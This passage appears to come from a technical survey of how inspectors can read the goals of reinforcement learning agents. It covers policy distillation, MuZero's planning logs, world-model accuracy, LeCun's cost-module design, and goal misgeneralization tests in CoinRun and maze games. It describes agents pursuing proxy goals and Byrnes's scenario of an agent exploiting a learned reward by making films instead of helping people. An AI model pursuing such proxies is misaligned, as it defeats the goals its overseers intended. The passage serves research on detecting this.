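An inspector can avoid the activations by using *policy distillation*, which trains a simple policy to imitate the complicated one, and then reading the simple policy. Dispoto and colleagues distill agents into a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of features. A linear policy can't copy everything, so their method trains it both to match the original agent's action probabilities and to favor actions with a high advantage according to that agent's Q-values.

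Dispoto and colleagues tried it on an agent that trades a financial asset. A standard measure of feature importance gave weight to most of the agent's many inputs, but the distilled policy amounted to one rule: buy if buyers are offering more volume at the best price than sellers, and sell short if they are offering less. They describe its profits as satisfactory compared with the original's. The test was forgiving because trading cost nothing and the original agent had learned to predict only the immediate price change, so it had no long-range plan for distillation to lose.

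The method comes with a guarantee about how much return the imitation can lose:

$$J_I - J_E \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2$$

$J_I$ and $J_E$ are the expected returns of the imitation and the original, and $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the imitation's choices according to the original's values. $D$ is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With a discount of 0.99, the factor in front of $D^2$ is about 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.014. A linear imitation of a complex policy is unlikely to be that close in every state, so the inspector would probably have to rely on experiments.

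Similar returns don't guarantee that the imitation chooses actions for similar reasons, either, because it learns only from situations the original has met. The method also needs Q-values. Dispoto and colleagues distilled value-based agents, which have them, but anyone distilling a policy without a critic would have to estimate the advantages separately.

Training a readable policy from the start can avoid the loss of fidelity. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with decision trees. In its case study, an agent learned to cross a grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. Reading the tree revealed that it depended on this layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree trained on varied layouts solved them and was still readable. The tree was the policy, so the explanation matched the agent exactly,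 but this only works for tasks that a readable tree can solve.

### A plan is not yet a goal

The Sokoban studies are the best evidence so far that an inspector can read a policy's plans, but they show much less about its goals. The researchers already knew that the agent should push boxes onto targets, and they used that knowledge to choose concepts and to recognize a finished plan. In the corridor, a decoded plan of "right, right, right" would look the same whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the end wall.

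The closest thing to a goal in the Sokoban network is the set of kernels that start routes backward from a target, and these respond to the target's red color. An inspector who had never heard of Sokoban could learn from this that plans lead to red squares. They could then paint a useless square red and see whether the agent pushed boxes there, to test whether it pursues the color or something else that targets share. Other researchers have tried to retarget a maze-solving policy through its internal representation of a goal. Retargeting an agent this way gives more direct evidence of what it pursues than rerouting it to the same destination.

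An agent could also have a goal without making plans. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that model-free agents can act with intent, as people can when they act out of habit. They cite a legal definition under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They think model-free agents plausibly meet this definition because they have a reward function. But a trained policy doesn't contain its reward function, so the inspector still has to find out what in the policy, if anything, amounts to wanting an outcome.

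Recent attempts to read goals from networks also start from goals that the researchers already know. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes the goal's location, with low precision, from a language model that navigates a grid. It also reports preliminary experiments that edit the model's activations using examples with the goal moved. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a network to predict the behavior of agents that pursue a series of subgoals. Probes identify the current subgoal about 50% of the time from the middle layers, compared with 30% from earlier ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead predicts an agent's preferences from how it was trained, without reading them from the network.

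### The labor involved

Testing a critic requires edited states and a prediction about their values. To read a policy, Bush and colleagues had to guess how the agent might store a plan, label about 107,000 recorded positions, train the probes and design 75 levels by hand, which they then rotated and reflected. Taufeeque and colleagues went through 96 channels one by one. This work let them redirect the agent's next moves, whereas reading the Crafter critic's values did not show whether they influenced the agent.

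AI systems can now do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but no access to the web or the original results. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. It did best at finding concepts that probes could decode and worse at using them to change the Sokoban agent's behavior. It also missed that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

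## Read an agent that plans with a learned model

Bush and colleagues needed probes to find the Sokoban agent's plans. An agent that plans with a learned model computes lists of actions, predicted states and scores, so an inspector can save them directly. In the corridor, the log of a planner that searches four steps ahead from cell 1 would show that going right four times leads to cell 5, with predicted rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10 and a score of 7.29. It would also list the 15 other four-step plans, which all score zero because none reaches the coin.

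### What the log contains

How much of this an inspector can understand depends on which parts a programmer wrote and which parts training produced.

| Design | Predicted states | Scores | Hardest part to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known simulator and hand-written reward | Real states of the task | Calculated by the written rule | The sheer number of plans |
| Learned model with a reward output | Activations of a network | One predicted reward per step | What each predicted state stands for |
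| Learned leaf evaluation | Real states or activations | One number for everything after the search stops | Which future the number stands for |
| Policy trained inside a learned model | Generated only during training | None when the agent acts | Why the policy chose the action |

A predicted reward is more informative than a Q-value because it shows the reward separately from the distance to it. An inspector can edit the starting observation, for example by moving the coin, and see whether the predicted reward moves too. The value estimate at a leaf of the search tree combines reward and distance again. MuZero outputs both predicted rewards and value estimates, so its log is easier to interpret for the next few steps than for anything later.

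The Dreamer agents belong in the last row. They train on trajectories that the model generates, and the trained policy then acts without searching. An inspector can still run the policy inside the model from the current state to forecast what the agent will do, but the agent didn't use that forecast to decide.

### A model that only has to get values right

MuZero's model learns to predict reward, value and good moves, but never has to predict what the agent will see. The theory behind such models is *value equivalence*. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states, define the one-step update

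$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right]$$

where $\pi$ picks the action and the real environment supplies $r$ and $s'$. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update with the model supplying them. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that fewer models qualify as the two sets grow, until only the true one is left. With small sets, a model can be wrong about most of what the agent would observe and still qualify.

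Suppose a robot has two moves to reach a coin worth 10, and a vase is in the way. Its first move goes either around the vase or through it, and its second reaches the coin. The discount factor is 0.9.

| First move | What happens | Logged prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around | The vase survives | State $z$, reward 0, then reward 10 | 9 |
| Through | The vase breaks | State $z$, reward 0, then reward 10 | 9 |

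The model may use the same internal state $z$ for "halfway, vase intact" and "halfway, vase broken", because the same reward follows from both. It then gives the correct value for every policy, so the robot can plan perfectly with it. The log contains no trace of the vase, and a probe can't recover from $z$ whether the vase is broken, because the two situations produce identical activations.

The missing information also makes the goal harder to change. Suppose the owner wants to deduct 5 from the coin's reward if the vase is broken, and retrains only the reward output, using equal numbers of examples with broken and intact vases. That output receives the same $z$ in both cases, so it learns to predict the average, 7.5. Both plans score 6.75, although their true scores are now 9 and 4.5. The owner would have to retrain the part of the network that produces $z$.

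Value equivalence allows this merging but doesn't require it, so a real network may well keep some trace of the vase. To check, an inspector can run the model on pairs of observations that differ only in the side effect and compare the internal states.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar plans

Value equivalence also depends on the set of policies $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains only "always go around", a model that predicts a reward of 100 for going through the vase is still value equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that minimizing a version of MuZero's loss also minimizes a value-equivalence loss, but only for the policy that collected the training data. The result doesn't cover the other policies a planner has to compare with that one.

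*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how well the model handles those alternatives. The researchers trained MuZero agents on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and Breakout. They then ran sequences of actions from states the agents had visited, in both the learned model and the real environment, and compared the discounted rewards.

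The errors for the agents' own behavior were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions on the cart, and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. On the cart and the lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

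The researchers replaced the leaf evaluations with random play inside the model to see how much the model contributes to planning. They also ran the search with and without guidance from the policy output.

| Task | Agents | Training steps | Search without the policy output | Search with the policy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 30 | 100,000 | Works partly, but much worse than with the real environment | Beats the policy alone |
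| Lunar lander | 30 | 1 million | Fails completely | Beats the policy alone |
| Breakout | 20 | 500,000 | Fails completely | Doesn't beat the policy alone |

The policy output saves time and also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In a check on the cart task early in training, the model made smaller errors on the sequences explored by the guided search than on those explored by the unguided search.

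The ordinary MuZero agents, which kept their leaf evaluations, performed much better than their policy outputs alone in all three tasks, including Breakout. Some of the benefit of planning must therefore come from the value output. He et al. also cite an earlier study that found little benefit from planning after training in most domains, so an inspector can't assume that the logged search determined the action.

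These results make the log least reliable for explaining why the agent rejected a plan, which is what inspectors most want to know. A low score for an unusual plan may mean that the plan is bad or that the model never learned about it. If a simulator is available, the inspector can run a sample of rejected plans in it and compare the real rewards with the logged ones. The study covers three small tasks and one kind of model, and He and colleagues warn against generalizing to models with extra training objectives.

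### Jiang's counterexamples

More data wouldn't always fix the model. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives two cases in which a simplified MuZero loss leads to the wrong model. This loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded rewards when it is run forward on the recorded actions.

In the first case, a light turns red or green with equal probability after the agent's first move. Pressing "left" on red or "right" on green earns 1, and the other choices earn 0. The recorded agent presses buttons at random. Even the true model has to pick the color at random, so it is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 1/2. A false model that always predicts a gray light, with a reward of 0.5 for either button, has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore favors the false model, even with unlimited data.

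An inspector reading the log would find a gray light that never appears in reality. The false model also predicts only 0.5 for the game, although an agent that waits for the color and presses the right button earns 1. A planner that relied on the model would therefore choose a guaranteed 0.6 over the game.

MuZero's full loss also includes a term that trains the value output, and this term has a similar problem. Suppose red is worth 1 and green 0. When the model predicts red but the real light turns green, training moves the value of red toward the return that followed green. If the model's guesses are independent of the real light, the value term is lowest when both colors are valued at 0.5. *λ-models* (2023) proves that the value term can fail in this way even with a perfect model, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) gives a similar proof.

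In the second case, the environment is deterministic. The agent makes a series of left or right moves, and only the last move affects the true reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The false model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for going right every time. With 20 moves, an agent that acts at random produces that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake will almost never show up in the recorded rewards. A planner using this model would go right all 20 times because the predicted reward is 100, but it would receive 0.

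The data includes each individual move many times. A standard method that also checks the predicted next state would find the error with a reasonable amount of data, because the false model keeps a separate state for every history and the real task doesn't. An agent that kept learning would also correct the mistake once it tried the sequence. Jiang presents both cases as limits on what the loss can guarantee in general, and cites work suggesting that the loss may be sound for some well-behaved control problems.

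### Models that can draw their predictions

A model trained to reconstruct its observations can't merge the two vase states if its reconstructions are accurate. The Dreamer agents use models trained this way. The network compresses each image into a *latent state*, predicts the next latent state from the action, and uses a decoder to turn latent states back into images. An inspector can decode a whole predicted future and watch it as a video.

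According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), latent states trained only for reconstruction may keep irrelevant detail, while those trained to predict reward better preserve what the planner needs. But side effects that the designer forgot to penalize are also irrelevant to the reward, so training to predict reward may discard them. Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they survive either. A crack that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up 0.1% of the picture, so a model can leave it out with very little increase in reconstruction error.

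The videos can also be wrong. Jiang cites work in which models trained on raw pixels produced images that the real system could never show. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested whether three modern models follow the real physics of simple control tasks. The three are DreamerV3, the Dreamer design described above; TD-MPC2, which plans with a model trained partly on reward and value; and LeWM (LeWorldModel), which learns without rewards or reconstruction and plans afterwards.

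They fed the same random actions to the model and the simulator. They then compared the latent state that the model predicted with the one it computed from the real observations. A score of 100% means that they match perfectly. These are some of the results for swinging up a pole on a cart:

| Model and input | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true positions and velocities | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
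| TD-MPC2, true positions and velocities | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true positions and velocities | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward when its 30-step match was 5% as when it was 83%. Without the velocities, the image-based models estimated speed poorly, and the match after 10 steps was 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 29.6% for TD-MPC2 with three images.

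The random actions took the models into situations that the trained agents may rarely meet, which could account for some of the error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy outputs and planned with the predicted states alone, to test directly whether those outputs compensate for inaccurate predictions. Agents with accurate models did as well as before, but the image-based agents did much worse on the pole tasks, so the removed outputs had been making up for poor predictions. Someone who inspected only the predicted states of such an agent would have missed much of what made it succeed.

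Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used linear probes to decode object positions and scores from two world models of Breakout and Pong. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions correspondingly. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it concerns what the model predicts, not what the agent pursues. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* is more directly about behavior. It finds that small subnetworks store and act on what the agent remembers, and that a small part of the original network is enough to control goal-directed behavior.

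Some newer designs drop the decoder. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes a Dreamer variant that predicts compact internal representations instead of images, because reconstruction can make an agent focus on striking but irrelevant details. Researchers can still train a decoder afterwards, as in *LeWorldModel* (2026), but it can recover only the information in the latent state. If the model had merged the two vase states, the decoder would have no way to distinguish them and might well produce an image of an intact vase for both.

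### A separate, explicit objective

If training mixes an agent's goals into everything else it learns, an obvious remedy is to keep the goals in a separate module. Yann LeCun proposed such an architecture in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The *critic* is trained to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent looks for actions that keep the total cost low.

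The version in LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, has a task cost for the predicted outcome and *guardrail* costs that apply along the way. In symbols, the agent chooses the actions that minimize

$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{s}_t)$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps. LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result. AMI Labs, the company LeCun works with, aims to build systems of this kind that are "controllable and safe".

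This design would make the vase problem much easier to handle. The owner could add a guardrail cost of 5 for a broken vase, and the robot would go around it without retraining. The owner could then check the log to see which cost ruled out the other route. A planner like LeWM also has no learned value or policy to make up for bad predictions, so it can succeed only if its predicted states are good enough. They often aren't yet, as LeWM's reward of 195 from images shows.

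The guardrail works only if the predicted state includes whether the vase is broken. LeCun's preferred models learn without rewards, so training doesn't push them to leave out the vase just because it earns no reward. But they are designed to leave out irrelevant or unpredictable details, so somebody has to check that those details don't include anything a guardrail depends on.

A planning agent can also learn to act without producing the log. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2022) describes using the results of planning to train a policy that can act without planning. That would make the agent faster, but whenever it acted this way, an inspector would have to read the policy instead.

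### Byrnes's objection

Writing the objective separately doesn't ensure that the agent pursues it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that in situations unlike any in training, the intrinsic cost has to give sensible scores and the critic has to predict them correctly.

LeCun's paper suggests making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. No programmer can write a formula for joy, so Byrnes supposes that people rate video frames and a network learns to predict their ratings. Freezing that network makes it immutable, as LeCun requires, but its predictions can still be wrong. The agent might discover that films of happy people also score well, then that adding certain odd textures raises the scores further, and end up making those films instead of helping anyone.

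The critic adds a second source of error. Even if the intrinsic cost were perfect, the agent would choose plans by the critic's prediction of it. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be a bad plan whose cost the critic badly underestimates. If the critic makes such an error on one plan in a million, a planner that compares a million independently drawn plans has a 63% chance of encountering at least one of these errors.

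MuZero's policy output reduces this risk by keeping the search near familiar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in making an agent avoid unfamiliar ideas, but expects the obvious methods to cripple its ability to learn and invent. An agent meant to do original research has to consider plans nobody has tried.

A commenter on the post pointed out that LeCun's cost module probably receives the world model's latent states, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the cost generalize, but would make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to judge latent states they can't easily interpret. Those states also change as the model learns, while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed.

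Byrnes still thinks the separation can be useful. If researchers could read the trained critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motivations directly with what they intended, without first writing a perfect cost function. It also helps to know where the world model and the value function are stored and how each one learns, even if neither is readable. Another commenter objected that these labels can mislead, because the world model may end up containing some of the planning and values, and the actor's values may differ from the critic's. The TD-MPC2 experiment gives this objection some support, because the outputs labeled value and policy were compensating for errors in the part labeled as the model.

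## Test which goal survives a change of environment

Training alone can't show whether the corridor agent learned to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end, so the inspector has to test the agent in an environment where the two goals require different actions.

### Separate the features that coincided with reward

The inspector starts by listing every feature that accompanied reward in training, such as objects, colors, places, directions of movement and intermediate steps. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests paying most attention to features that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often, because an agent can learn these more easily. The inspector then builds environments where the features no longer occur together and, before testing the agent, writes down what it would do if it were pursuing each one.

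Two tests are enough to tell apart three candidate goals in the corridor. In the first, the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3. In the second, the owner lengthens the corridor to eight cells, puts the coin in cell 8 and starts the agent in cell 6.

| What the agent pursues | First step, coin in cell 1 | First step, coin in cell 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | left | right |
| Cell 5 | right | left |
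| Moving right | right | right |

The policy "always go right" matches the last row, and neither test alone would have identified it. Realistic agents need many more tests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests agents trained in over 100 ways, each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

The inspector should score the critic separately from the agent's behavior, by recording the values it assigns to the same test states. With the coin in cell 1, a critic that responds to the coin should value cell 2 above cell 4. A critic that has learned only positions will still value cell 2 at 8.1 and cell 4 at 10.

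### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

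An agent that ignores coins still picks up many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come from being better at staying alive rather than from any interest in coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

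Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that uses no reward information from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compares images from 50 levels with moved coins to the images that earned reward in training, and produces two reward functions that fit the training data. In CoinRun, one rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained on the one a person chose got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method depends on the right goal being among the candidates, and this test covered only one game, in which the two candidate goals were obvious.

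Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of proxy goal in three maze games:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

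In the cheese maze, the agent still relied partly on location after training with the cheese in different places within a small area near the corner. The yellow line is a different problem, because the training reward fits "yellow" and "diagonal line" equally well, and only the designer knows which one mattered. Collecting keys was a useful step toward the reward while keys were scarce, but in the test the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

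Calling these failures goal misgeneralization requires showing that the agent is still competent. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over simple rules $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the first number is larger on average. The researchers tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they reached a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes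 infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence of competence is that the agent still gets through the levels.

### Did the actor and critic learn different goals?

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

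Langosco and colleagues then replaced the solid end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked just before the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned the goal "move right" and the critic had learned "move to the wall". They argue that if the two had been consistent, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

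A single Q-table can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't justify that inference. The corridor's highest value is 10, in cell 4, where one more step right gets the coin. Suppose the owner removes the coin and opens the end of the corridor onto new cells, whose entries in the table are all zero. In cell 4 the agent compares 10 for "right" with 8.1 for "left" and steps right, and the value drops from 10 to 0. The agent has walked past the peak of its value function, although it has no separate actor that could have learned a different goal.

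To stop at the wall, an agent would have to predict that going through leads to a state of lower value. Neither Q-learning nor PPO makes that prediction when choosing an action. A planner with an accurate model of the new wall could, and it might well stay at the wall if it used this critic to evaluate leaf states.

Reward prediction also easily explains why the critic's values peak at the wall. The reward was always there in training, so a critic that predicts reward should give its highest values there, whether or not the agent's goal is to reach the wall.

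The critic probably gives the coin little weight because the wall had always been enough to predict the reward in training. An accurate forecast for an actor that ignores coins would also give them little weight, but the critic's training included no examples of the actor running past a coin. Moreover, Armstrong and colleagues' agent picked up the coin in more than half the levels, which an accurate forecast would reflect.

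The experiments show that an actor and critic can extrapolate very differently even when they share all their convolutional layers. An inspector who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted, all 114 times, that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Values depend more on the particular level

Ordinary new levels, where the reward stays in its usual place, make it easier to study whether values or policies generalize worse. Most of this work uses Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with randomly generated levels. These studies measure only how well an agent's skill carries over to new levels, not whether its goal does.

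*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, another platform game. Two levels start with the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds. The right move is the same in both, but a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.99, the starting values would be about 7.9 and 6.1. Nothing on the screen shows how long the level is, so the critic can predict these values only by memorizing which background belongs to which level.

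If the actor and critic share a network, the actor may learn to rely on those backgrounds too. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that features that are good for predicting returns may be poor for choosing actions.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents trained on more levels did better on new ones but predicted values less accurately. This correlation is only weak evidence that accurate value prediction hurts generalization, since adding levels makes memorizing harder and also improves generalization in other ways. Their experiments with separate networks are more convincing. They trained the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less on the length of the level, and trained a second network to predict values. This and a small extra change raised the average score on new levels to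 164% of PPO's. When they made the policy network predict values instead, the agent did worse on new levels, even with a separate value network.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the features of separate actor and critic networks contain. The table compares them with the features of a shared PPO network on Procgen.

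| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row supports Raileanu and Fergus's account. Garcin and colleagues also prove that an actor with less information about the level has a tighter limit on how much worse it can do on new levels:

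$$\text{training return} - \text{return on all levels} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information the actor's features contain about which level it is in, and no value exceeds $D/2$ in magnitude. With 200 levels and values of at most 10, the limit is $2\sqrt{I}$. Cutting the information by 20% lowers this limit by only about 11%, so the theorem explains little of the improvement by itself.

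In their assembly-line example, an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs only to distinguish good parts from defective ones, while the critic, if the agent acts perfectly, needs the number of parts left. The critic's ideal features therefore predict the return perfectly but don't show whether to accept a part.

Using separate networks doesn't completely isolate the actor from the critic. The actor's features contained 37% more information about value than the shared network's, although the actor wasn't trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collects. The critic's estimates affect which actions training reinforces, and this steers the agent toward situations that contain more information about value.

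The two studies differ on whether splitting the network alone is enough. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which the split made training much worse, because the policy lost the steady learning signal that value prediction provides. Garcin and colleagues found that splitting the network improved PPO on both training and new levels, even compared with a shared network with four times as many parameters.

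### Temporal-difference learning may be part of the cause

Critics usually learn from the difference between successive value estimates, as with $\delta$ earlier. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can weaken generalization. They split the error in a table of values into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number $\lambda_i$, which is 1 if the error is the same in every state and close to −1 if it flips sign at each step. During training, the error in each pattern shrinks as

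$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,\exp\left(-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\,t\right)$$

With a discount of 0.99, an error that is the same in every state shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while an error that changes sign at each step shrinks at a rate of 1.99. The agent therefore learns the sharp differences between neighboring states about 200 times faster than the overall level of the values. If it learned directly from complete returns instead, it would correct every pattern of error at the same rate.

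A neural network trained with temporal-difference learning has to fit sharp differences in value early, which teaches it to treat similar states separately. Lyle and colleagues found that value-based agents came to update their estimates almost like a lookup table, where changing the entry for one state leaves the others alone. In networks trained with policy gradients, an update in one state had a large effect on the policy in others. Distilling a trained agent into a fresh policy network improved its results on new Procgen levels. These findings are evidence against temporal-difference learning more than against value functions in general.

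### Q-learning has caught up on unseen levels

If values generalize badly, agents that act directly on them should do worst in new environments, and for some years they did. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that much of the problem was poor exploration. They trained Q-learning agents to cross a 5-by-5 grid from one corner, then started them from a different corner. The agents stored their values in tables, so no neural network could overfit. Agents that explored by taking occasional random actions did badly from the new corner because they had rarely visited the states along the way. Agents that deliberately tried less familiar actions reliably found the best route.

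On new Procgen levels, a Q-learning agent with a similar kind of exploration more than doubled the typical score of an earlier Q-learning agent and roughly matched Raileanu and Fergus's method. In the Minecraft-like game Crafter, it scored 11.7%, compared with 4.6% for PPO.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. When an action earns a reward, the network tends to raise that action's value in the next state too, because the two states look alike. The update for the first state then uses this inflated value, which raises the estimate again. In the worst case, with a discount of 0.99, a single reward of 1 can produce a value estimate of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An inspector could easily mistake that estimate for a strong preference.

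With changes to limit this and other instabilities, Chen and colleagues' agent averaged 0.40 on new Procgen levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. But the PPO result comes from the original Procgen paper, and newer policy methods had beaten it by a wide margin. The agent still performed poorly on Chaser, Heist and Maze, where rewards are sparse.

Model-based agents are competitive too. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports an average Procgen score of 66.0 for Dreamer, 64.9 for PPG (a policy-gradient method that trains values in a separate phase) and 42.8 for PPO. Dreamer and PPG differ much more on individual games. PPG scored 31.3 to Dreamer's 8.6 on Bigfish, but 13.4 to Dreamer's 23.8 on Plunder.

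So a critic's predictions seem more tied to particular levels than good actions are, but this isn't enough to reject agents that act on values. None of these comparisons moved the coin away from the end of the level, so they don't show whether a Q-learning agent would be more or less likely than PPO to learn "move right".

### A better model can make a wrong goal worse

An inspector can test a planner's predicted rewards directly by moving the coin and checking whether they move with it. If they don't, the planner has the kind of biased reward model that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns about, and improving the planner's other parts may make the problem worse.

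Suppose a corridor planner's reward model has learned to predict 10 for reaching the right-hand end. The coin is now in cell 1 and the planner starts in cell 3. If its movement model is so poor that it steps left or right at random, it reaches the coin before the right-hand end half the time. With a perfect movement model, it goes straight to the right-hand end and never gets the coin. A tester who counted only coins might conclude that the better movement model had made the agent less skilled, when it had made the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

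Some planners propose target states and then work out how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that adding an estimator that rejects bad targets reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. The estimator should help when a proposed target is impossible to reach, but it would be less useful in CoinRun, where the end wall is a reachable but wrong target.

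### Train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short

Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels worked because the designers already knew what to randomize. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that searches for such levels automatically. It uses *regret*, which is how far the return of policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in level $\theta$:

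$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1, without discounting, and is on the left in 1% of corridor levels. A policy that always goes right then averages 0.99, while the best possible average is 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can therefore end with this policy, which will get no reward if every coin is on the left in deployment.

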